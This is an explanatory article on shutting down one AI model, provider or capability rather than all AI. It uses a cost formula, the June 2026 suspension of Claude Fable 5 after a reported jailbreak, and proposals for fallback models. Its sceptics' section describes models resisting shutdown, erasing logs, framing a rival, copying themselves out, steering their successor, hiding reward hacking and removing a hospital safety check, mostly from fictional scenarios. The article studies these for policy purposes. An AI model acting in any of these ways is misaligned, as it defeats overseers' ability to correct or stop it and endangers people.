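# Switching off one AI model, provider or capability instead of all AI

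## Why dependence makes AI hard to switch off, and what a targeted shutdown is

A targeted shutdown stops one AI model, one company's AI services or one AI capability while other AI services keep running. A wholesale shutdown stops all advanced AI systems, or a whole class of them, at once. The difference matters for a common question about AI risk, which is whether people can just turn off a system that turns out to be dangerous.

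*Un-unpluggability*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, responds to that question, which officials at the British foreign ministry had put to its author. It lists six properties that can make a system hard to unplug. For example, a system might gain power too quickly for anyone to react, or spread copies of itself across many machines. Dependence differs from the other five because it requires nothing clever from the AI. A bank or a hospital has come to need the system, and switching it off would cause harm. The dependence objection is the argument that people will not switch off a dangerous AI in time because too much relies on it.

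### How reliance uses up the time to act

The objection is that organisations hand more and more work to an AI system and let go of the people and software that used to do it, so stopping the system becomes more disruptive each year. Because a shutdown over a false alarm would then do real damage, whoever has the power to stop the system asks for stronger proof of danger first. That proof takes longer to gather, which leaves less time to act.

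In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that the simple case for an off switch assumes people can spot the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop those components without creating a worse hazard. Dependence undermines the last assumption. An organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, they write, but still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

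Suppose a payments company uses one model to screen transactions for fraud (the figures are invented). In the first year, the company still employs the analysts who used to do the screening, and turning the model off would cost $1 million in slower checks. By the fourth year, the analysts have left, shops expect approval within a second, and turning the model off would stall card payments for days and cost $50 million. Someone now suspects that the model misses a pattern of theft, which would cost $500 million if they are right.

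In terms of expected cost, stopping the model is worth it when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the harm that stopping it would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. The company should therefore stop once p rises above C/H. In the first year that threshold is 1/500, or 0.2%. In the fourth year it is 50/500, or 10%. Say the evidence builds slowly, so that p stands at 3% in March, 6% in April and 15% in June, and the theft comes in July. The first-year company stops the model in March. The fourth-year company stops it in June, with weeks to spare instead of months.

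Given its costs, the fourth-year company is right to wait, so the objection is hard to answer by telling people to be more careful. A reader commenting on *Un-unpluggability* took this reasoning further and predicted that it would become "unthinkable to pull the plug" even if everyone agreed there was a 1% chance that the systems would be used to bring about human extinction.

Real decisions are messier, mostly in ways that lengthen the delay. The people who would lose from a shutdown are often not the people it would make safer, so they have a reason to fight it. *Un-unpluggability* raises the question of who the "we" is that would do the unplugging, and adds that agreement is harder to reach when the danger is more ambiguous. According to *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are slow to turn off a source of revenue, and when they saw models planning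 to steal their own parameters, they explained away each incident by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived. Some of those explanations may well have been right. When the probability of danger is 3% or 6%, the innocent explanation is usually right, which makes it easy to accept.

The $50 million is the cost of stopping the model if nothing replaces it, so that the work stops too. A second commenter beneath the essay said outright that everything would fall apart if a future AI "singleton" (a single system that runs everything) halted. Careful versions of the objection accept that preparation can help. The essay recommends planning ahead to relieve the harm that a shutdown would cause, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that independent fallback systems, human expertise and tested procedures can reduce the cost. But the question "can we unplug it?" suggests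 only two options, everything on or everything off, and people who raise the objection usually consider only those two.

If the payments company had a second model ready from another supplier, and switching to it cost $5 million, the company's threshold would fall from 10% to 1%, and it would again act in March. The hope is that a targeted shutdown will lower the cost of switching off a model in this way, so that companies act sooner.

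### How a model reaches its users

Whether anyone can stop one AI without stopping the others depends first on how companies deliver them. A large model is a very big file of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a company loads onto specialised chips in a data centre. None of it is on the user's phone, so, as If Anyone Builds It points out, turning off the phone does nothing to the model. The user's text goes to the data centre, where the chips compute a reply and send it back. The provider, which is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, can therefore withdraw it from everyone by refusing to answer requests. The exception is open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy and nobody can recall it.

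Most people use a model through an app or a website. Businesses more often connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for sending requests from one program to another. Each request names the model that should answer it. A developer who wants Claude Fable 5, one of the models at the centre of the June 2026 case, writes "claude-fable-5" in the request, according to Anthropic, the American company that makes it. Switching to a different Claude model can be as simple as changing that name, though the new model may not do the job as well.

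Businesses can also buy a model through a cloud company that already rents them computers and storage. Fable 5 went on sale through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. A shutdown has to cut off access to the model through all of these channels.

Providers keep several models running at once, largely because of price and capacity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* notes that Fable 5 costs twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model that Anthropic offers to the public. A firm that wants to sort a million emails has little reason to pay for the stronger model. Anthropic also couldn't be sure of having enough computing power for everyone who wanted Fable 5, so it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for two weeks and charge separately after that. Older versions also stay in service because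 customers have tested their software against them and don't want to repeat the tests. As a result, substitutes for a suspect model (the one that responders believe may be dangerous) are often already running in the same data centres.

### Model, provider and capability

A targeted shutdown can cut at the level of the model, the provider or the capability.

In a model-level shutdown, the provider withdraws the suspect model and keeps serving its others. A provider-level shutdown stops everything one company offers, at least for some customers. The United States government did this to Anthropic in 2026, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. In February, after Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. In March, the Pentagon declared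 the company a "supply chain risk", which required the military to stop too. Private customers outside defence contracting could keep using the models.

A capability-level shutdown leaves the model running but removes some of what it can do. Fable 5 had one built in from the start. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for signs that someone is harvesting Fable 5's answers to train a rival model. When they detect either, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice of the switch. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also admitted that the classifiers catch some harmless requests.

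The levels are not always distinct. Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable 5, which has the full safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which has some of them lifted for selected users. Stopping only Fable 5 would leave the same parameters in use in Claude Mythos 5. That might be acceptable if the fault lay in the safeguards, but responders would have to stop both if it lay in the model.

### The suspension of June 2026

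On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. This programme lets defenders of important software use Anthropic's strongest models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

Within days, the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), administration officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then called at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. According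 to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, the 90-minute limit came with the written order that evening, so the exact deadline is unclear. Fortune's source for *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) said the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before the demand.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the written order arrived at 5:21 pm. The order used export controls, which can treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm,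 but Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Over the weekend senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington to meet White House officials. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Access returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the cut-off, with the cloud resellers to follow. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding, so the shutdown of the whole model was replaced by a somewhat wider shutdown of one capability.

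A reported jailbreak (a technique for getting a model past its safeguards) set all this off. The worry was that people would misuse Fable 5, not that the model was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its makers did not intend. In its own assessment before release, Anthropic had rated misaligned behaviour in the underlying model as low, about the same as in Opus 4.8.

Even the existence of a jailbreak is disputed. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, said it described a technique defenders use, not a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government also had supporters, including Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, whom the law firm Steptoe cites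 as calling the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown did little to reduce the danger that prompted it, because models that were still available could do the same thing.

The case shows that a provider can withdraw one model from users around the world within five hours of a written order while its other models keep working. It also shows that a shutdown can be much broader than the order required if the provider lacks a simple tool such as a nationality check.

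The loss of Fable 5 is weaker evidence about dependence than it looks, because the model was only three days old. Anthropic wrote that it was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure describes who had access, and on 8 June all of them had been managing without it. Steptoe warned that a team which standardises on a single model had just seen a preview of losing it without notice. "Preview" seems the right word, since losing Opus 4.8 after firms had spent months building their work around it would be a harder test. The gap did let researchers study developers who had to do without Fable 5, though after only three days with it.

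Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model voluntarily is harder to interpret. The company refused for hours, even though a substitute was ready and customers had barely begun to rely on the model. That might suggest that a shutdown can be slow even when it would cause little disruption. But Anthropic disputed that there was any serious danger, and a company that puts the probability of danger (p) near zero will refuse even if very little would be lost by shutting down.

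A misaligned model would also raise problems that did not come up in June. Responders would have to recognise the misalignment, which the model might hide, and ask whether Opus 4.8, which was left on in June and comes from the same company, had the same tendency.

### What would have to be true

That last worry belongs in the formula. If a substitute has the same defect as the suspect model, a shared fault, then changing over costs money and removes no danger. Let s be the probability that stopping the suspect model really does remove the danger, supposing the danger is real. The company should then stop when

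p > C / (s × H)

With the $5 million changeover and s equal to 1, the payments company's threshold is 1%, and it acts in March. If the second model has a 90% chance of having the same fault, s is 0.1 and the threshold returns to 10%, so the company waits until June, as it would have done with no substitute. Sienicki and Sienicki argue, without numbers, that spare capacity helps only if it is sufficiently independent of the failure.

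Whether targeted shutdown makes dependence matter less depends on several questions that evidence can settle, at least in principle. Someone must be able to stop the suspect model separately and have the authority to do it. C stays low only if the substitute does the same work without much loss or rework, and only if its provider has the headroom, meaning free computing capacity, to take on the extra customers. Keeping s high requires models that do not go wrong together. The formula also assumes that people who can stop a model with little disruption will do so on weaker evidence, which is a claim about how companies and governments behave and could be false.

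## The case for stopping one system and keeping the rest running

A substitute makes a shutdown less disruptive only if it is ready when the problem arises. Advocates of targeted shutdown therefore write mostly about preparation, and they differ over who should do it. One proposal would have regulators require AI developers to prepare. Others rely on customers, including governments that buy AI for their own use.

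### Safe fallback

*Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, a LessWrong post, starts from the same question as *Un-unpluggability* and accepts much of the dependence objection. It describes a future in which AI systems check card payments for fraud, control hospital patients' medicine doses and coordinate food supplies, so turning them off could cost millions of dollars or kill people. The post proposes shutting down the dangerous AI and temporarily switching to weaker models that people have more reason to trust. Regulators would require AI companies to build and test this arrangement, called safe fallback, before anything goes wrong.

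The precedent for an AI fallback is the rule that hospitals must have backup power. A hospital generator only has to keep the ventilators and operating theatres going until the mains supply returns. An AI fallback could be similarly limited, because many services, such as tutoring for students, could stop for a while without major harm. The author sees two differences. Power cuts are usually accidents, whereas someone may trigger the AI fallback on purpose, and it isn't obvious what an AI system should fall back to.

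The post calls for a legal requirement because a developer keeps the profits from running its model but would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe, so it would prepare too little if left to itself. The post was partly a reaction to an incident in which GPT-4 started producing nonsense and OpenAI took seven hours to fix it. Customers notice nonsense immediately, so OpenAI had a strong reason to hurry. A developer would be under less pressure to fix a danger that customers couldn't see.

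The post gives one example, set in a future where GPT-5 exists. A company uses GPT-5 through OpenAI's API to monitor its computers for attacks. OpenAI then receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch a cyberattack, which makes the model unreliable for this work. OpenAI sends a fallback notice to customers who use GPT-5 for cyber defence and immediately routes their requests to GPT-4, reformatting the prompts to suit the older model. The company brings in on-call human security experts to monitor alongside GPT-4. OpenAI also makes its detectors for jailbreak attempts more sensitive. Depending on the threat, it might move GPT-5's other work to GPT-4 as well. OpenAI restores GPT-5 once it has analysed the threat and fixed the problem. The two companies chose and tested all these steps in advance.

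OpenAI acts here on credible reports, without waiting for proof, and the customer is never left undefended. The rerouting is realistic, since Fable 5 already passes some requests to Opus 4.8. The human experts are less certain to be available. They make up for some of what GPT-4 misses, but companies tend to let such staff go as they come to rely on AI. A rule that covered only the developer's side of the plan would not ensure that the customer keeps them.

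The triggers on the author's list include misalignment, a jailbreak that spreads widely, an ordinary bug that ruins one model's performance, and misuse that the provider cannot trace to particular users. The bug is the most likely of these, and a developer that prepared for it would have done much of the work needed for the others. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, contains a similar idea. Its emergency measures include moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version.

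The author had thought about the proposal for only about 15 hours and calls the ideas "unconfident". The largest gap is the choice of fallback. The author offers weaker, trusted models as an "initial answer" but suggests that narrow AI systems or software without AI might be better. If models have been possibly misaligned for five years, the last one that people were sure about could be many generations old, and going back to it would badly hurt performance. The author also asks whether a jailbreak that works on the strong model would work on the weak one, and how long each service can be down. A self-driving car can't wait even a few seconds, so some fallback models would probably have to stay loaded on idle chips.

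The proposal mainly covers AI that runs on servers under a company's control. The author expects that powerful models will eventually run elsewhere, either because they escape or because people set them up that way. Fallback might still help then, since the authorities could shut down a whole data centre with less harm to the services it hosts.

### Two suppliers and a local copy

Customers can prepare for a suspension without waiting for a law. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) considers how countries without a leading AI developer should respond to the June suspension. It recommends that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep one open-weight model as a fallback. For work that matters to security, it recommends regularly practising the switch to the open-weight model. A withdrawal like the one in June would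 then "degrade capability rather than remove it".

Buying the same model through a second seller doesn't provide a backup. Woodward and Rogoyski note that firms using Anthropic's models through the big cloud companies lost them at the same moment as everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic and not to the cloud companies. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* warns British businesses that even when a model runs in a local data centre, its supplier can still connect and shut the service down. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want the customer to store the parameters of its open-weight model itself and to have enough hardware to run it.

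That hardware is expensive. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that hosting models for government and essential services would cost a country tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They respond to the complaint about expense by saying that changing prices, competition and earlier withdrawals have already pushed many organisations to use several suppliers. That is true mainly of organisations with money. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few leading models.

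Woodward and Rogoyski worry about losing access to a good model and say little about dangerous ones. This makes the proposal more useful for safety in one respect, because a customer doesn't have to believe in misaligned AI to want a second supplier. The first might go bankrupt, raise its prices or get into trouble with a government. NEPIC points out that rules in some industries already require organisations to withstand foreseeable disruptions, and relying too heavily on one AI could breach them. If enough customers prepare for these ordinary reasons and a provider later needs to stop a dangerous model, many of its users will be able to manage without it.

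The open-weight copy appeals to Woodward and Rogoyski because no foreign government can switch it off, though they acknowledge that anyone can remove its safeguards. But if the model turned out to be dangerous, every organisation with a copy would have to decide separately to stop using it.

### Replaceable models in military systems

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe in more detail how to build a system whose model can be changed. Writing after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, they worry that a company whose model is deeply embedded in military work can end up deciding what the military may do. They propose "replaceability", which means that a system can swap one model for another, or carry on in a reduced mode, without losing its policies, its records or human authority over decisions.

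To achieve this, Wei and Shu propose putting the models inside a layer of software that the state owns. The layer decides which model gets each task and converts every model's output into a common format, so that later steps don't depend on how one supplier does things. It also holds the rules about which cases need a senior officer and who must approve an action. If those rules existed only in a supplier's prompts or hidden safety filters, they would disappear along with the supplier. Wei and Shu suggest that anyone buying such a system ask whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. Their paper is a design argument, and they didn't build or test the system.

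American policy has moved some way in this direction. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated a week before the order against Fable 5, blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It gives military and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they can quickly bring in advanced models from several companies.

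The same memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that their personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A provider that discovered its model was misaligned could withdraw it from private customers that evening, but would need the government's approval to withdraw it from the military. Wei and Shu likewise treat withdrawal by a supplier as a threat to guard against. These safeguards make it harder for the provider to stop a model, while replaceability makes it easier for the buyer to do so. That is a good exchange if the buyer notices the danger first, but often the provider will, because it can see how its model behaves across all its customers.

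### Safety in variety

A broader argument holds that a varied population of AI systems is safer than a uniform one, whoever is in charge of it. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) calls diversity one of the oldest defences against systemic failure. In a monoculture, a population whose members are all alike, each member may be strong, but one weakness can bring them all down. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites ecosystems, banking and science as fields where diversity has reduced this kind of risk, and borrows a measure from biology to count the effective number of distinct AI models. Ecologists calculate it as

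D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i. If three models each do a third of the work, D is 3. If one does 90% and the other two do 5% each, D is about 1.5, so a market with three suppliers can be closer to having one. The shares also determine how much work a shutdown displaces. Stopping one model moves a third of the work in the even market, but stopping the leader moves 90% of it in the lopsided one. This is why concentration, the degree to which AI use is gathered in a few models or providers, matters so much to the case for targeted shutdown.

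According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), organisations that use several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) usually build them all on the same model, because standardising is cheaper and easier to maintain. One unusual input can then make all the agents fail at once, and their agreement looks like a sign that they are right. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests deliberately designing in diversity, partly because AI agents seem to vary less than people do.

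*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that using a mix of models, which it calls engineered heterogeneity, reduces risk because more things must go wrong before a harmful action gets through. The paper compares this with checks and balances among people, which can't make failure impossible but do make it harder for one person to do damage unnoticed. It doesn't present the mix as proof that a system can be trusted, and it accepts that the approach can fail if the models share a hidden flaw.

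Most of this work is about catching errors while every model is running, so it supports targeted shutdown indirectly. An organisation that already uses different models to check one another has connected them to its software and knows roughly how well they perform. If it has to stop one, it has already done some of the preparation for relying on the others.

### The premises

These proposals come from people with different worries, but the reasoning they offer in favour of targeted shutdown can be set out as one argument:

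1. People depend on a service, such as fraud screening, and not on the particular model that provides it.
2. The fault lies in one system, so stopping that system removes the danger.
3. A substitute can provide the service well enough until a safe model is available.
4. Therefore stopping the suspect model costs only the gap between its work and the substitute's, plus the expense of changing over, and not the whole value of AI.

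Whether people depend on a service rather than on one model is partly a matter of design. A firm that has spent a year adjusting its prompts and tests to one model depends on that model, at least for a while, and even in the GPT-4 example someone has to change the prompts. Wei and Shu's common format is an attempt to prevent that dependence in advance. The premise that people depend on the service also leads to a dispute over who can cut off the suspect model and nothing else.

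Stopping one system and keeping the rest running is safe only if the others don't share its fault. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research that found models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews studies of AI-written software in which diversity helped but fell well short of making failures independent. The risk of a shared fault also depends on the replacement. An older model from the same developer is easy to switch to, and people have had longer to find its faults, but the newer model's fault may have come from it. A rival's model is less likely to share the fault but will probably need more rework.

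Whether a substitute would work "well enough" is disputed on two grounds, quality and capacity. A customer can settle the question of quality by practising the switch, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. But a successful test when demand is normal doesn't show that the second supplier could cope if all the first supplier's customers switched at once. Only the local copy avoids that problem, because it runs on hardware the customer has reserved.

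If the premises are true, stopping one system costs less than stopping all of them. The lower cost would lead to an earlier shutdown only if cost is what holds developers and governments back, and in June Anthropic also disputed the danger.

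## The case that a targeted shutdown fails when it matters most

Sceptics of targeted shutdown worry about a misaligned model capable enough to obstruct anyone trying to stop it. They can accept that a second supplier helps when a model has a bug or its provider goes bankrupt, and still expect targeted shutdown to fail in the case that could be catastrophic.

The case consists of four separate arguments, and many of the examples come from two works of fiction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, follows a company called OpenBrain whose best model, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with strong rivals and an Agent-4 that resists being shut down. The stories illustrate ways a shutdown could go wrong but are not evidence of how likely those failures are.

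### The substitute may have the same fault

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 becomes misaligned because complete honesty didn't earn the highest scores in training. OpenBrain could check the answers in only a few areas. Elsewhere, training rewarded claims that looked honest, whether or not they were. A rival that trained its model the same way could expect the same result.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call loss of control the default outcome of building artificial superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at every important task) in the near term. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They expect the problem to be general, rather than limited to one careless company, because nobody can properly inspect the goals a model has picked up in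 training or knows, even in principle, how to do so.

Barnett and Scher don't discuss replacing one model with another, so applying their argument to targeted shutdown is a reconstruction, though it follows quite directly. If every leading model is dangerously misaligned, the chance that stopping one of them removes the danger (s in the formula) is close to zero.

*AI 2027* comes closest to making the argument in print. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, restarts older models and trains a replacement called Safer-1. Safer-1 is "still misaligned" because its training is largely the same, but it has been made to reason in plain English, so the staff can read its reasoning and catch any plotting. OpenBrain gets a usable substitute even though both models are misaligned. However, Safer-1 speeds up AI research only by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

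The argument therefore holds only if the substitute shares the tendency and is capable enough, and hard enough to watch, for the tendency to be dangerous. The argument is strongest when only another frontier model could do the work, whether the crisis is fast or slow. It doesn't apply when the fault is specific to one model, such as a bad update, or when a much weaker model could do the work.

The AI Futures Project scenario is more hopeful about rival models. It argues that having more companies at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one succeeds at alignment, as the fictional Elaris Labs does. It also says that variety makes it more likely that some models are misaligned, and its writer notes that he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of his team. Even if he is right, responders have to know which model is aligned.

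### Responders may stop the wrong system

In his story, the US government doesn't know which model is misaligned, so it orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Over a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. But Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President orders OpenBrain to terminate Agent-4 because it seems the likelier culprit, and lets Elara-3 continue under strict controls. Soon afterwards, he transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

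His guess happens to be right. If it had been wrong, he would have switched off the aligned model and given its computers to the misaligned one. He could have stopped both without having to guess.

Responders could also identify one dangerous model correctly and miss the others. This argument, too, is a reconstruction, and the figures that follow are invented. Suppose three models on the market are misaligned, and testing has an independent one-in-three chance of exposing each. On average, testing exposes one of them, and the chance that it exposes all three is 1 in 27, or about 4%. If responders stop only the models they have caught, at least one dangerous model will probably keep running, and customers of the stopped models may switch to it.

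The models that pass testing may also be the ones that are best at hiding misbehavior. In the AI Futures Project story, a third company sees its model cheating less often in training, then discovers that much of the cheating has become harder to detect. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that several systems can do harm together even when each works as designed, in which case stopping one ends the harm only if the rest depend on it.

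This argument assumes that several advanced models are in use at once. The scenario with altered logs also assumes that the suspected model is very capable and that the crisis moves too fast for a longer investigation. The argument is weak when good records connect the harm to one model. Earlier in the same story, a model called Neuro-2 updates the software that dispenses a hospital's medicines and removes a safety check to make it faster. Four patients die, and when the developer finds in the logs that Neuro-2 was aware of the risk, it immediately takes the model off the market. Likewise, in June 2026 nobody doubted which model Amazon's researchers had tested. Responders who can't tell which of two models caused the harm can also stop both if a third can do the work, but each extra model they stop brings the disruption closer to that of a wholesale shutdown.

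### The suspect model may already have spread

Taking Neuro-2 off the market doesn't put the safety check back into the hospital's software. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to, and a capable model could leave much of the process running after the model is switched off.

A targeted shutdown could leave copies of the model running elsewhere. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity and lets Chinese hackers steal its parameters before anyone orders it off. When the Chinese developer decides to freeze it too, Agent-4 first sends copies of itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud companies, then publishes its parameters online. The American authorities get the parameters removed from the major sites, but by then any government with enough chips can run the model. The President's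 order does stop Agent-4 at OpenBrain, but stopping it there no longer matters much. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project concedes in a commentary that the original *AI 2027* was unrealistic on this point, because its Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

*AI 2027* considers a model less likely to escape than to stay where it is and design its successor, since someone might notice an escape. Agent-4 works on the next model, Agent-5, and plans to make it loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain. If OpenBrain then replaced Agent-4 with Agent-5, it would be carrying out Agent-4's plan. Agent-4 even helped with the project that trained Safer-1, the supposedly cautious replacement.

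*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) considers how authorities might track down a rogue AI. If its copies are in a few data centres, investigators could trace them, for example through their internet addresses, and shut those centres down. If the copies have spread to home computers or a network of hijacked machines, tracing them could be "effectively impossible". For that situation, the paper's suggestions for further research include turning off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, though it is unclear whether even these would work.

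This argument applies to a shutdown of all AI as well as a targeted one. If every AI company turned off its servers tomorrow, a copy that had escaped to a cryptocurrency-mining farm would keep running. The argument is therefore a reason to act early and to know where the world's AI chips are. It requires only one model that can escape or sabotage other systems, with enough time and access to do so before anyone becomes suspicious. It doesn't apply to a model that runs on known servers and whose work people check before using it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that disconnecting such a model is a practical and effective safeguard.

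### A half-measure may use up the time for a full stop

The fourth argument is also a reconstruction. The closest published parallel is the other ending of *AI 2027*, in which a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 after some quick fixes, including a change to its written rules and a little retraining. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 is still misaligned. The safety team has lost the debate, and Agent-4 is now more careful.

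Stopping one model could have a similar effect. The public would see that the government had acted, and officials who wanted to go further would lose their best evidence, because the model that worried everyone would be off. Meanwhile, the other models would get stronger. Barnett and Scher, who have a related worry about emergencies, say that governments must survive the immediate threat and then install "robust solutions rather than shallow, local patches". They consider measures against urgent threats insufficient without the means to sustain a long halt.

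Stopping all AI gets harder the longer authorities wait. Barnett and colleagues cite 2025 forecasts that the computing power available for AI would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Authorities would have to find and monitor all that hardware. If the parameters of powerful models leak in the meantime, those models could become impossible to control.

The argument works only if the crisis moves fast enough for a few lost months to matter and the remaining models are dangerous or about to become so. It also assumes that people would have agreed to a full stop if a targeted shutdown hadn't been available. That is doubtful at present, since Barnett and Scher themselves say there isn't enough political will for a halt. If the realistic alternative is to do nothing, a targeted shutdown doesn't take up time that would have been put to better use.

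A targeted shutdown might even make a full shutdown more likely. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that weak rules can do little about misalignment, but supports some of them as a step towards a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. For instance, regulators would need to know who can build advanced AI before they could forbid it. Similarly, a government that has stopped one model will have learned whom to call and how long a shutdown takes. In a slow crisis, it could use that knowledge to stop the others later.

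### Keeping the means to halt AI broadly

Sceptics want governments to prepare for a broader stop before they need one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) observes that there are ways to deactivate individual AIs but no off-switch for AI development, and proposes an international one. Barnett and Scher's version, the Off Switch, consists of the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI worldwide, for decades if necessary. They ask governments to build it now to have the option, even if governments never agree to use it.

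Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on an essay, published about a week after Fable 5 returned, that recommends a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. The slowdown would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Such an agreement addresses dangers that all the leading models might share.

Barnett and colleagues divide the necessary powers by stage: authorities may need to restrict a model's initial training, its post-training (later training that shapes its behaviour) or its inference (running the finished model). If a dangerous model already exists, limits on training come too late, and authorities have to control the chips that run it.

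The paper finds no technological obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centres or installing kill switches in them. Chips that can verify their own location remotely are much further off, and no working prototype exists. The paper also describes a moratorium on making new AI chips. This would be easier to check than most agreements because the factories are few, large and expensive, so rival countries could see whether production had stopped.

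Halting training wouldn't immediately take anything away from customers, so their dependence on AI is less of an obstacle to it than to turning off models already in use. The AI Futures Project scenario suggests that a halt would still be disruptive. Its treaty shuts down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power. Only 13% of the total had been serving customers, and inspectors try to protect those services, but companies still have to ration them and temporarily withdraw their most expensive models, and the economy is in disarray.

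Supporters of targeted shutdown can reply that the four arguments show only that a wholesale option is also needed. The sceptics' own proposals support this. Barnett and Scher suggest that the Off Switch could have several levels, stopping different activities for different lengths of time, because human misuse and a rogue AI may call for different responses. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian parliamentarians, according to openparliament.ca, that building an off-switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development".

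Preparing substitutes may also make the drastic option easier to use. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* raises the possibility of letting AI developers shut down one another's models remotely, to discourage reckless racing. They would be more willing to do so if their customers had substitutes.

How much this helps depends on the kind of fallback. If the payments company's fallback is a second AI model, the company can stop the first for $5 million, but stopping both still costs $50 million. A fallback that uses human analysts or older software would help whether the company stops one model or both.

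## What can be switched off separately, and who can order it

A substitute is useful only if someone can stop the suspect model and leave the substitute running. Providers can do this, and they can often restrict the suspect model much more narrowly instead of stopping it entirely. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of options for a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous after release. The developer can restrict particular users, limit how often anyone uses the model, remove some of its abilities, ban certain uses or shut it down.

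They anticipated the dependence objection and wanted a range of smaller responses partly so that developers would be more willing to act as a precaution. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had withdrawn its science model Galactica after three days, too soon for other businesses to have built much on either. They worried that companies would be slower to withdraw a model built into many other products.

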